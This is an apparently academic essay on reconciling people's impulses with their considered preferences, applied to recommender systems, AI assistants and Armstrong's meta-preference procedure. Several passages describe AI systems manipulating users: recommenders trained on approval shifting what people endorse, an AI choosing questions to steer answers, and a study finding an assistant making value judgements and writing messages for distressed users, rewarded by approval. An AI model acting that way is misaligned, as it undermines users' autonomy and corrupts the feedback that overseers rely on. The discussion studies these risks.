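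Their objection is that psychology gives no reason to believe this agent exists. A cafeteria customer might pick cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. With perfect memory, attention and logic, he would notice that the arrangement affects him. But neither choice rests on a false belief or a faulty inference, so he couldn't work out by reasoning alone which he really prefers. He may want different things in different circumstances. By the same argument, a Ruth who reasoned perfectly might still feel the pull of the videos more strongly at one in the morning than at breakfast, and she could not show by logic alone that either feeling was mistaken.

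Sugden would rather economists asked whether people have the opportunity to get what they want when they want it. On his view, a responsible person can regard all her choices as her own, even if they are inconsistent.

Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman make a related argument in their 2020 book *Escaping Paternalism*. If someone is patient about next month and impatient about tonight, her preferences conflict, but the conflict doesn't show that the patient ones are correct. She could become just as consistent by being impatient about everything. They also object to counting the harm that a later, indulgent self does to the planning self while ignoring the reverse, since a strict planner can deprive a person of pleasures she would have been right to enjoy. And people often have their own ways of managing temptation that outsiders may not see. If Ruth already allows herself late nights only before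 a free morning, a lock set by someone who knew only how long she scrolled could leave her worse off.

These arguments seem right about what the experiments measure. Allcott and colleagues attribute 31 percent of social media use to self-control problems, meaning use beyond what people would have chosen in advance. That excess is a mistake only if the advance choice was better. Bernheim and Rangel's welfare criterion ranks options only where a person's relevant choices don't conflict, so it would not rank Ruth's options for the night unless there were some other reason to discount one of her choices.

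But they don't show that every conflict is just a difference in taste, because some errors are errors from either point of view. With no bonus, the gym members predicted 11.5 visits in four weeks and made 7.2. Phone users in the control group underestimated their future use by about 4 percent, even after the researchers reminded them of their recent use. A person who plans her evening around a false forecast has reason to correct it, whichever desire she sides with. If Ruth picks up her phone every night believing she will watch one video, and then watches thirty, she isn't getting what she meant to choose even when she picked it up.

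The arguments also give no one a reason to stop Ruth from buying a lock with her own money. The critics mainly object to planners and policymakers who claim to know which of her preferences is the real one. An assistant that enforced her breakfast instructions against her later protests would be harder to classify, because it would be following her own instructions while also deciding which of them counted.

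A phone limit could instead make Ruth wait, as many did in the 2020 experiment. In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues explain that people feel less temptation when deciding about a few minutes from now than about this instant, so they are more likely to choose what they would have preferred. Ruth also knows things about tonight that she didn't know at breakfast. If she still wants the videos after twenty minutes, that is better evidence than her first tap that she has a reason to stay up, though someone with a strong enough craving would simply wait. The researchers are still studying how long the delay should be. Twenty minutes might be too long for someone who needs to check a message and too short for someone who would happily wait an hour.

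## Recommender systems and AI assistants built on endorsed preferences

A lock or a delay does not change the feed. When Ruth's twenty minutes are up, her phone will offer the same kind of video as before, because the software bases its recommendations on what she watches. A designer could instead have the software predict what Ruth would ideally want and recommend that. Researchers have built a small recommender of this kind and tested it on several thousand people.

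### Recommending what people would ideally read

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues showed 898 people social media posts for 52 news articles. For each article, participants answered two questions on a 100-point scale: "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?" and "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?" They also said how likely they were to read it now and to save it for later. The researchers then picked ten articles based on how much people's actual and ideal ratings differed, and trained models to predict a person's actual and ideal ratings of those ten from their read-now and save-for-later answers about the other 42.

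The preregistered main experiment had 6,488 new participants, who answered the read-now and save-for-later questions about the 42 articles but not the question about ideals. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to receive the article the model predicted they would most *actually* want, the one it predicted they would most *ideally* want, or one picked at random. Both kinds of personal recommendation did better than random ones on every measure.

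The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models would have picked different articles. The ideal model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, and the actual model was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal.

| Measure (ratings from 1 to 7 unless marked) | Actual | Ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
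| Liked reading it | 4.12 | 3.77 |
| Found the recommendation helpful | 3.83 | 4.32 |
| Expected the recommendation to make them better off | 3.37 | 4.06 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | \$1.84 | \$2.19 |

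Khambatta and colleagues had predicted the direction of all these differences. Their one failed prediction was that people who got the actual recommendation would be more likely to read similar articles in future.

The figures for choosing to read come from a somewhat artificial choice between the recommended article and one picked at random from the ten. Everyone then had to read the recommended article whatever they had chosen, so the reported reactions didn't come only from keen readers. The differences in the table were similar whether or not people had chosen the article. But on a real platform, the 60 percent who passed over the ideal recommendation would have got nothing from it.

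Reading one article in one session is also very different from using a feed. The difference in willingness to use the service again was small, and people often predict their own behaviour badly, as the gym members did. Ruth might value one article on pensions but abandon an app that offered her nothing else. Or she might come to enjoy such articles, in which case a single session would understate the benefit. Because the ten articles were chosen for the gaps between people's actual and ideal ratings, the results probably exaggerate how much the two kinds of recommendation would differ across an ordinary feed.

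The "better off" ratings may just repeat the ideal preference rather than test it. Someone who thinks finance tips are worthier than gossip will say that she would ideally read the tips, and also that reading them made her better off. The ideal group's rating was 0.69 points above the actual group's before reading and 0.71 points above it afterwards. People may have predicted the value of the articles very accurately, but if the later ratings reflected what they got from reading, some disappointment or pleasant surprise might have changed the gap. Many people seem to have given their opinion of that sort of article twice. A more independent test would check whether anyone used the finance tips, or ask again a month later. Enjoyment is the measure in the table least likely to repeat the ideal preference, and it was higher in the actual group.

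Another reason for caution is that people's ideals seem to have been more alike than their actual wants, at least for the articles in the training data. If the researchers had recommended the article with the highest average ideal rating to everyone, people would have rated it 65.1 on that scale. Personal predictions raised this only to 68.3. For actual preferences, they raised the rating more, from 52.5 to 59.1. Some articles may be more useful to nearly everyone, but people may also share a view of what they are supposed to want.

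### What Twitter users said they wanted to see

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, studied the recommender Twitter was already using. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected two sets of ten tweets for each. One set came from the top of the user's personal timeline, which Twitter ranked by predicted engagement, such as replies, retweets and time spent looking. The other was the most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. For each tweet, they asked whether the user wanted to be shown tweets like it.

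Users rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher overall than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the political tweets selected by the algorithm 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the chronological set. The algorithm's political tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking, so the ranking increased use while hardly improving people's opinion of what they saw.

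Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's twenty or so tweets by her own answers and kept the top ten. The new timeline contained less anger, less partisanship and less hostility between political sides than Twitter's. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Users saw less hostility towards their own side, but about as much towards the other side as in Twitter's timeline. Their feelings about the other side were not measurably better than with Twitter's ranking.

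The small pool may partly explain this. About half of the tweets were there because Twitter expected users to engage with them, so the pool may have held few civil tweets from opponents. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, they greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more of their own side. But that version serves a goal the researchers added, since the users had rated the tied tweets equally.

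Asking people about each tweet gives a more deliberate preference than tracking their clicks, but it doesn't show whether they want to have that preference. Someone might say she wants to see tweets mocking her opponents and also wish she enjoyed them less. Ashton and Franklin would call this a guilty pleasure, and a timeline built from her answers would show her more of these tweets.

Ranking content by users' survey answers is practical. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms already use predicted survey answers in ranking, and that doing so can make users more likely to keep using a platform. But platforms have far fewer survey answers than clicks, and rankings still depend mostly on engagement.

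### How much clicks, likes and replies can show

The philosopher Étienne Brown thinks this reliance on engagement frustrates second-order desires by design. In *Recommended Selves* (2026), he imagines skipping one video and watching another for twelve seconds. He may have enjoyed the second video and want more like it, or it may have caught his eye although he considers such videos a waste of time. He may also have hated it, or his wife may have started talking to him. A recommender that uses only behaviour can't distinguish these cases, so it will probably show him more such videos in every case.

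This is clearly right for a single view. Over thousands of views, some of the explanations can be told apart, because Brown's wife will interrupt dull videos as often as exciting ones. But more viewing data may never distinguish people who enjoy the videos from people who regret them, as with Ruth's month of scrolling.

Some kinds of behaviour may still reveal more than others about what people value. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024. They asked users about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and societal security, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. Users tended to follow accounts that expressed their own values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. Among posts from those accounts, the values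 that X's algorithm amplified had a correlation of −0.15 with the user's own. In a replication, this second correlation was 0.04 for Republicans and −0.20 for Democrats.

People's likes and reposts fitted their stated values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, but their replies did not (0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats), presumably because people often reply to argue. According to Epstein and colleagues, X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The algorithm may therefore learn most from the behaviour that least reflects what people value. The evidence on replies is limited, since the researchers recorded only 961 engagements with labelled values, from 149 people, and only a small share were replies. They also haven't tested whether replying causes the mismatch.

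These results count against the strongest version of Brown's claim, that second-order desires can't be inferred from behavioural data, although a stated value isn't a second-order desire. The experiment by Khambatta and colleagues also counts against it, because their models predicted ideal ratings from answers about reading and saving. But those answers were more deliberate than clicks, and the models could learn which patterns go with which ideals only because 898 people had already said what they would ideally read. So Brown is still right in practice that a recommender can hardly respect second-order desires without asking people about them. He acknowledges that most users ignore the controls platforms already offer, such as a button to see fewer posts of some kind.

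### Separating enrichment from temptation

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, propose a way to combine ratings with choices. In their model, every item has two values for a given user. Its enrichment, $u$, is what she gets from it by her own standards, and its temptation, $v$, is its immediate pull. When she chooses, she picks the option with the highest score

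$$C = \lambda^C u + (1-\lambda^C)\,v,$$

and when she rates an item afterwards, her rating reflects

$$F = \lambda^F u + (1-\lambda^F)\,v.$$

The key assumption is that $\lambda^F > \lambda^C$, so people give enrichment more weight when they rate than when they choose. If the weights are known, the two scores are enough to work out the enrichment:

$$u = \frac{(1-\lambda^C)F - (1-\lambda^F)C}{\lambda^F - \lambda^C}.$$

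Suppose Ruth's short videos have a choice score of 8 and a rating score of 4, while a documentary has 5 and 7. With $\lambda^C = 0.25$ and $\lambda^F = 0.75$, which are typical values in Anwar and colleagues' simulations, the enrichment is 2 for the videos and 8 for the documentary. If her ratings are free of temptation, so that $\lambda^F = 1$, the figures are 4 and 7. If $\lambda^F$ is only 0.5, they are −4 and 11. All three sets of figures fit her scores exactly. The documentary always has the higher enrichment, but the videos range from mildly worthwhile to harmful, which matters a great deal when a system decides whether to show them. Anwar and colleagues estimate the weights from many users and items together, by assuming that a few underlying features explain everyone's tastes.

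The model also has no term for a wish to look good. If Ruth rates the documentary highly because educated people admire it, the formula counts that wish as enrichment.

Recommending whatever is most enriching would often fail anyway, because people don't have to watch it. One of the researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, kept it for four months and returned it unwatched. (He or she finally saw it on a fifteen-hour flight.) The proposed system therefore considers what the user will do if she turns the recommendation down. If she accepts an item with probability $P$, and her alternatives off the platform have an average enrichment of $\bar{u}_o$, the item's expected value is

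$$P\,u + (1-P)\,\bar{u}_o.$$

Anwar and colleagues prove that recommending the item with the highest expected value in each round is also the best strategy over many rounds. They assume the platform knows everything except which outside alternative the user currently has.

Suppose Ruth would accept each of three recommendations with the probability shown below. If she declines, she will either read angry posts on another app (enrichment 1) or sleep (enrichment 9).

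| Recommendation | Enrichment | Chance she accepts | Expected value if the alternative is angry posts | Expected value if the alternative is sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 30% | 3.1 | 8.7 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 80% | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| Short videos | 2 | 95% | 2.0 | 2.4 |

When the alternative is angry posts, the system should offer the science show, which is good enough and tempting enough to hold her attention. It should offer the documentary when the alternative is sleep, mainly because she will probably ignore it and go to bed. Recommending nothing would be even better, with a value of 9. A platform that sells advertising has little reason to adopt a rule that sometimes encourages users to leave.

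The system outperformed competing systems in simulations, including one based on real film ratings from the MovieLens website. But the researchers had to invent the record of which films people had been offered and turned down, and they assumed that temptation didn't affect the ratings. The simulated users also behaved according to the model. Nobody has yet tried the system on real viewers, so the results show only that it works if the model is right.

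Anwar and colleagues suggest letting people choose at the start between this system and one based on engagement. They argue that the self who makes that choice would always pick their system, since it serves that self's goals. That may be true of Ruth at breakfast, but she might well choose the engagement-based system if the app asked her at one in the morning.

### When the system changes the evidence it reads

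All these methods assume that Ruth's ideals stay fixed while the software measures them, but a recommender can also improve its predictions by changing the person. Ashton and Franklin point out that a recommender performs better if its users become more predictable, and that training a system to maximise engagement gives it an incentive to change what they want.

Switching the target from clicks to endorsement doesn't remove this incentive. Suppose Ruth's app asks her every week whether she is happy with what she watched, and is trained to raise her score. It could do this by finding better videos, or by showing her cheerful people explaining that guilt about phones is a scam, after which she would approve of the same videos she used to regret. Nobody at the company would have to plan this, because if scores tend to rise after such clips, a system trained to raise scores will show more of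 them.

Recommendations can also change second-order desires by changing what people believe about themselves. Brown describes a BBC journalist, Ellie House, who realised she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept suggesting series and playlists with lesbian or bisexual themes. He counts this as a gain in self-understanding. He contrasts it with an invented case, in which a progressive Muslim called Farah sees a lot of conservative religious content, concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, and distances herself from her relatives to correct this. The app chose the content because of her neighbourhood, so her new wish to change herself, though sincere, rests on a mistake about a ranking algorithm.

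In his 2016 post *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Stuart Armstrong proposed that an AI should model people's meta-preferences explicitly, but warned that it could influence which ones people endorsed by choosing what to ask. For example, an app could ask Ruth "Would you like to waste less time on your phone?" or "Should you be allowed an hour to yourself at night?" She might honestly say yes to both. If the app learned which question produced the more convenient answer, it could then ask only that one.

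An attempt to serve people's considered interests can produce data that trains a recommender system to work against them. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. For a week in spring 2022, the platform promoted short clips in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it ranked these clips higher for a randomly chosen 10 percent of users until each had been shown one. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

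During the one-week campaign, late-night use was 14.75 percent higher and total use was 2.18 percent higher in the group that was meant to get more sleep. Eight weeks later, late-night use in that group was still 3.6 percent higher.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it, and that it adjusted their feeds once they watched the campaign's clips. After the experiment, categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content tended to take up more of the feed, while books, cars and current affairs took up less. Viewing of live broadcasts, which a different system recommends, didn't change, so people had not simply grown fonder of the platform.

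The pattern fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Games gained a larger proportion than celebrity entertainment, which is a little odd if the system had discovered a taste for celebrities. People also became more likely to watch what the app offered them in almost every category. The researchers attribute this to better matching within categories, but they can't entirely rule out that the clips worked as advertising. They didn't measure whether users were better or worse off.

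Whatever the mechanism, a user who watched the clip to the end because she liked the singer would look the same in the platform's log as one who watched it because she agreed that she should be in bed. If Ruth had been one of the users, the software could have treated her interest in going to sleep as an interest in more videos. Luo and colleagues also suggest that platforms could deliberately use such campaigns to discover hidden tastes, but acknowledge that this conflicts with the campaigns' original purpose.

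### Consent, old data and limits on influence

Some researchers have tried to prevent recommenders from changing people's preferences more than a neutral alternative would. Micah Carroll and colleagues propose penalising shifts that would not have happened if the user had seen a random selection of items. Ashton and Franklin object that people welcome some changes. If Ruth's app got her interested in astronomy, she might be grateful, even though random videos would never have done so.

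They propose asking for consent instead. A recommender that could predict how an item would change a user's preferences could tell her beforehand and ask whether she was comfortable with the change. They compare this to film ratings, which warn viewers about a film's content. The recommender could also show her the preferences it has inferred. If it had inferred from a few evenings that she loved musicals from the 1970s, she could say that this was a passing mood.

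Asking for consent would respect Ruth's preferences about how her tastes change, since she could accept the astronomy and refuse a gradual increase in her taste for arguments. But a recommender would have to forecast effects on a particular person, while film censors only describe contents they can see. The platform in the sleep campaign didn't foresee that the clips would increase late-night use, so it couldn't have warned anyone. Because one video rarely changes anybody much, a useful request would have to describe the effects that months of such videos tend to have. Ruth would then have to read it, and most people ignore even simpler controls. Ashton and Franklin themselves see a deeper difficulty, which is that a recommender could first change someone's meta-preferences and then obtain her consent to everything else.

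Armstrong's safeguard is to use only evidence that the AI can't affect, such as a person's behaviour over the past year. The AI would then try to work out what she wanted then, rather than what she wants now, so it would gain nothing by changing her. Anything would count as a bias only if she regarded it as one at some level. (He also let higher-order preferences override lower ones, a rule he adopted for lack of a good way to weigh them.)

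This blocks the feedback loop in the sleep campaign, because a recommender confined to older data couldn't have learned from people's responses to the clips. But it also couldn't learn from anything else that has happened to them since. If Ruth has a baby in March, last year's evenings are a poor guide to what she wants in April. Last year's data are also free only of the new system's influence. An older recommender helped produce Ruth's late nights, and the new one would treat that influence as her own taste.

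The larger problem is that people express few endorsements in a year of behaviour. Armstrong considers asking what they *would* have endorsed during that year, but recognises that the answers would again depend on which questions were asked. A company could reduce this problem by having people outside the recommender team write the questions in advance, vary the wording at random and keep the answers out of any score the software is designed to raise, though someone would still have to decide which questions were fair.

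Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will change people's preferences and try to set limits. They treat a person's preferences as a state, $\theta_t$, that develops over time, and propose five constraints on any system that influences it:

- It should not create too much conflict between her immediate wants and her deeper commitments.
- At the end of the period, she should not be too dissatisfied with how things went, judged by the preferences she has by then.
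- Her preferences should stay within set distances of where they would have gone under some baseline.
- The factual beliefs behind her preferences should not become less accurate.
- When the system is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The first two are easy to satisfy in the wrong way on their own. The clips about guilt being a scam would end Ruth's inner conflict, and by December she would be happy with her year of videos. The constraint on beliefs would help only if the clips misled her about facts, such as how much sleep she needs. If they merely made her care less about mornings, protecting her would depend mostly on the limit on influence.

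For that limit, Kanwal and Tran measure the distance between the average preferences expected under the system, $\pi$, and under the baseline, $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big).$$

They cap this distance at every step and also cap its sum over the whole period. They describe the first cap as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits how far apart the two paths are, however slowly they separated. The sum can also count a small early shift as more than a large late one. Suppose Ruth's preference for sleep is a number between 0 and 1. A shift of 0.1 in the first week that lasts all year adds up to 5.2, while a shift of 0.5 in the last ten weeks adds up to 5. Because the formula compares averages, it could also register no influence from a system that was equally likely to push her strongly towards sleep or strongly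 towards videos.

Those details could be fixed. A harder problem is that a distance doesn't record *how* someone changed, so the limit can't by itself respect Ruth's preference-change preferences. Kanwal and Tran haven't tested the proposal, and they leave the measures, the limits and the baseline open. They concede that comparing a system against no intervention is inadequate where someone's existing path involves addiction or other harm.

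The sleep campaign suggests one practical way to get a baseline. The platform could see that the clips had backfired because it had randomly excluded most users from the campaign. A company could likewise keep a random group of users out of any new system and compare the two groups' endorsements as well as their viewing time. This would detect influence only after it had happened and only on average. It might also underestimate the influence because, as Luo and colleagues note, a recommender that learns from both groups may pass some of the effect on to the comparison group.

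### Standards for AI assistants

An AI assistant can ask Ruth what she wants and discuss the answer, which a video feed can't do. The assistant also has more ways to influence what she says. The companies that make assistants have published standards that address part of this problem.

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 treats a user's reliance on Claude as acceptable if she would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it. The case is different if she has said that she wants to improve her skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is bad for her. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants it to provide that support while showing that it cares about her having other sources. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted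 friend, and not out of compulsion.

In practice, Claude takes a request at face value unless it has some reason to think the user would object to relying on it. How well this works depends a lot on how often such reasons come up in conversation. Many chatbot users feel too dependent, as the American survey found, but few people mention this while asking for help with an email. Asking everybody about it would annoy most users and might make some start worrying about their dependence, but never asking would miss many people who would prefer to rely on Claude less.

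OpenAI's equivalent document is its Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described one part of an earlier version as balancing users' autonomy with precautions against harm or abuse. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on respecting users' real-world ties, under which models should support people's connections with others and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. This rule is easier to check than Anthropic's because it names particular harms, so nobody has to work out what a user would endorse. For the same reason, it offers less guidance on a student who has plenty of friends but has the assistant write all her essays.

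OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that publishing the company's standards gives people something concrete to examine, question and improve. To do that, people also need to know how the models behave. *HumanAgencyBench* (Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues, 2025) used simulated requests and a language model as the grader to test, among other things, whether assistants encouraged learning, kept appropriate social boundaries and avoided manipulating users' values. Support for users' agency was low to moderate. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation. The tested models predate Anthropic's constitution and have since been replaced, so the results don't show how well current assistants meet either company's standard.

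Evidence from real conversations suggests why a company can't check compliance just by asking users if they are satisfied. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma et al., 2026) used automated methods to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, make value judgements for them or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. In some cases, Claude wrote entire messages to partners or relatives, which users seemed to send word for word.

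Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more of this potential for harm. This may be partly because people like to be told what to do when they are upset. An assistant trained to win approval at the end of a chat would then learn to tell them what to do more often, much as a feed trained on clicks learns to show more of what people regret. Some users expressed regret after acting on what Claude wrote. If Ruth asks an assistant to write a message to her brother, her opinion a week later, after he has answered, is better evidence of whether she endorses that kind of help than her rating that night.

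## Rules for combining first-order and second-order preferences

Suppose an assistant has asked Ruth fair questions at several times of day. It has a good idea of how much she wants the videos and how much she approves of watching them. The two attitudes still conflict, and the assistant has to set tonight's limit on her phone. It needs a rule for combining the two attitudes, and learning more about either one won't provide that rule.

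### One evening under several rules

The limit can be 120, 60 or 30 minutes. Let $w$, between 0 and 1, be the weight on endorsement in a weighted average, and $1-w$ the weight on first-order desire.

| Evening phone use | First-order desire | Endorsement | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 10 | 0 | $10 - 10w$ |
| 60 minutes | 7 | 6 | $7 - w$ |
| 30 minutes | 3 | 8 | $3 + 5w$ |

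The average is highest for 120 minutes if $w$ is below 1/3, for 60 if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and for 30 if it is above 2/3. If endorsement has strict priority, the choice is 30 whatever the desire scores are. An assistant could instead veto any option with an endorsement score below 5 and then choose the one Ruth wants most, which is 60. People who agreed on every number in the table could still disagree about the limit.

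The weighted average also assumes that points of desire and points of endorsement are comparable. If the assistant had recorded endorsement on a scale twice as long, the scores would be 0, 12 and 16. Ruth's attitudes would be the same, but 60 minutes would now win for any $w$ between 1/5 and 1/2. With $w$ set at 0.3, the assistant would allow 120 minutes on the old scale and 60 on the new one.

The gaps between the scores matter too. If Ruth's endorsement of 60 minutes were 3 instead of 6, the order of her scores would be unchanged, but 60 minutes would never have the highest average. The highest average would be for 120 minutes up to $w = 7/15$ and for 30 minutes after that.

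One way to make the columns comparable is to rescale each to run from 0 to 1. With equal weights, 60 minutes then wins with 0.66, against 0.5 for each of the others. But suppose we add an option of 300 minutes, which scores 11 on desire and −24 on endorsement. Rescaling the columns to include it raises 120 minutes to 0.81 and 60 minutes to 0.72, so 120 minutes now wins. Adding an option that was never going to be chosen has changed the winner. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, an axiom that most people in the laboratory experiments approved of.

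A better method is to ask Ruth how much of one thing she would give up for the other. But her answer at breakfast would probably differ from her answer at one in the morning, and the assistant would have to decide which to use.

Strict priority and the veto don't require a common scale, but a tiny difference in endorsement can change their results. Strict priority would still pick 30 minutes if Ruth endorsed it only slightly more than 60. If her endorsement of 60 fell from 5 to 4.9, the veto would cut her time from 60 minutes to 30.

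### When the higher level always wins

Armstrong's 2016 post *Learning (meta-)preferences* adopted strict priority and counted something as a bias only if the person herself rejects it. She may reject an influence on her decisions, such as prejudice, or want her decisions to have a property they lack, such as consistency from one hour to the next.

He had doubts about the rule. A wish to stop procrastinating is good, he writes, but not if acting on it means losing too much imagination. He hoped that a third-order preference for imagination could partly override the second-order preference. He allowed four levels in all because he suspected that the process might not settle on an answer if the levels were unlimited.

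His example of a third-level preference begins with a joke about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. A waitress offers Morgenbesser apple or blueberry pie, and he orders apple. When she comes back and says there is also cherry pie, he replies, "In that case, I'll have the blueberry." Most people want to avoid choosing like this, so they have a second-level preference for the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

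Consider a guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake so as not to seem greedy. Offered a large, a medium and a small slice, she takes the medium one. If someone has already taken the large slice, she takes the small one, because the medium slice is now the largest left. Her choice between medium and small depends on a slice she was never going to eat, just as Morgenbesser's choice depended on the cherry pie. But on reflection, most people would say that her manners are fine and that the rule should make an exception for them. This third-level preference supports her first-level choice over the second-level rule.

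Strict priority doesn't always favour the more disciplined option. Ruth may have a third-level preference not to be someone who polices her own evenings. An assistant that stopped at the second level would allow her 30 minutes, while one that also considered the third might allow 120. The rule also gives the most authority to the highest level, which is usually the one a person has thought about least.

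Whether there is a conflict can depend on how we describe the options. If "taking the biggest slice on the plate" and "taking the same slice when a bigger one is there" are different acts, the guest breaks no rule and doesn't need a third-level preference to justify her choices.

Bruckner rejected strict priority for other reasons, and Armstrong later gave it up. In 2019 he wrote that a vague wish to meet some formal standard of behaviour need not overrule a strong love for a particular person.

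### When higher levels change the weights of lower ones

Armstrong made that remark in a research agenda that describes how an AI could build a utility function for one person at roughly one moment. His theorem with Mindermann had shown that behaviour alone can't reveal what she wants, so he starts from what goes on in her head. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. Collect her partial preferences. A partial preference compares two situations in her own mental model that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor, and has a weight for its intensity. Few of these are in her mind at any moment, so the AI also counts those she would form if someone asked her a short hypothetical question.
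2. Sort them by level. Preferences about the world and about her own identity go at the bottom. Meta-preferences about those go above them, and so do meta-preferences about the procedure itself. Each meta-preference may refer only to levels below its own.
3. Combine the preferences at the top level by a default procedure. This groups similar ones, extends them to cover new situations, puts them on a common scale and adds them up by weight.
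4. Use the result to change the weights at the next level down, or the way of combining them, and continue down to the first-order preferences.

Suppose Ruth's desire scores of 10, 7 and 3 equal her pleasure from watching (14, 8 and 3) minus her dislike of being tired tomorrow (4, 1 and 0). In her meta-preferences, she disowns some of her desire to watch the videos and endorses her wish to be rested. If we account for this by halving the weight on pleasure and doubling the weight on tiredness, the totals become −1, 2 and 1.5, and 60 minutes scores highest. If we triple the weight on tiredness instead of doubling it, 30 minutes scores highest.

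This has an advantage over averaging two scores, because Ruth's objection affects only the desire she objects to. If she disowned her taste for celebrity gossip, cookery videos would keep their full weight. But changing weights has no effect on a desire that doesn't exist, and the man who dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them has no liking to increase. Armstrong's procedure could count his wish as an identity preference, about the kind of person he wants to be, and add it in at the bottom level. The assistant would then have to avoid counting such a wish both as an identity preference and as a reason to change the weights.

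Armstrong thinks identity preferences may be too fragile to be added up like the others, and suggests combining them using something close to a minimum, so that a big gain elsewhere can't make up for losing one of them. If we apply a plain minimum to Ruth's original scores for desire and endorsement, the three options get 0, 6 and 3, so 60 minutes wins without anyone choosing a weight. But the result depends on where each scale starts. Adding 10 to every endorsement score would make 120 minutes the winner under the minimum, though it wouldn't change the ranking under a weighted average.

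The default procedure is partly meant to handle preferences that apply to themselves. "I want simple values" is itself a simple value. Suppose it doubles the weight of every simple preference, including its own. Its weight goes from 1 to 2, then 4, then 8, until nothing else matters. "Simple preferences should count for nothing" is also simple, so it reduces its own weight to zero. It then no longer cancels anything, including itself, so its weight returns.

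Armstrong prevents such loops by letting a meta-preference act only on lower levels, and by starting with a procedure that always produces an answer. People's meta-preferences may then modify that procedure in limited ways. He would accept an instruction about a step, such as "Give simple preferences extra weight", but not a demand about the outcome, such as "The final result should be simple". The drawback is that the procedure can't represent some things people sincerely believe, such as "Distrust all general principles, including this one." Armstrong leaves preferences that refer to themselves as an open problem.

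The result also differs from a reflective preference in the sense used so far, because it would reflect careful thought only as far as the person already wants it to. Armstrong wants the procedure to remove or qualify preferences that rest on factual mistakes. If someone wants to date a person only because he wrongly thinks it would make him happy and respected, the AI would keep the desires for happiness and respect and steer him away from the date. But the procedure would not correct bad values, so a bigot's utility function would be bigoted unless he had meta-preferences against his bigotry.

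The AI researcher Charlie Steiner doubts that people are reliable enough at the higher levels for this to work. In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019), he writes that people often say things about meta-reasoning "that would be disastrous if implemented", so he trusts an AI less when it takes more steps of meta-reasoning. The problem is worse because the procedure works from the top down. If Ruth once said that she wanted to be consistent above all, the remark could alter every weight below it. Armstrong answers that the procedure also includes all her other preferences, some of which are strongly against disastrous results. Those preferences offer some protection, as long as the careless remark hasn't already reduced their weight.

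Many people may also have few stable preferences above the second level. Franklin and colleagues note that people often settle conflicts among their preferences inconsistently, depending on their circumstances, who they are with and how the issue is presented. If Ruth has never thought about how to combine her preferences, asking her may create an opinion rather than reveal one. If nobody asks, the default procedure written by the designers determines nearly all of the result.

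### When endorsement decides which choices count

Economists who evaluate policies have looked for ways to avoid weighing first-order preferences against second-order ones. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) count option A as better than option B only if the person never chooses B when A is available. A single choice of B when A is available therefore removes the ranking of A above B, and observing more choices can't restore it.

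To rank more options, Bernheim and Rangel would discard choices that people make when they misunderstand their situation. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, which isn't evidence that they want to be run over. But Bernheim and Rangel see no convincing case for settling a conflict by a person's choice about which of her choices should count. Suppose Ruth decides at breakfast whether to count her breakfast choice or her night-time choice. She makes this decision hours away from the videos too, so it is no more neutral than her breakfast choice. Using a still higher choice to justify its special authority would raise the same question about that choice.

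In *Which choices merit deference?*, Ferreira (2022) uses endorsement to select among a person's choices. An observer asks the person whether she would want herself to make the same choice again, and keeps only the choices she confirms. In one example, Norah chooses an apple for next week, but when the time comes she chooses a Snickers bar. Later she says that, faced with either situation now, she would want herself to pick the Snickers. The observer discards the apple choice and concludes that the Snickers is better for her. A theory that counted only careful advance choices would instead imply that the apple is better for her.

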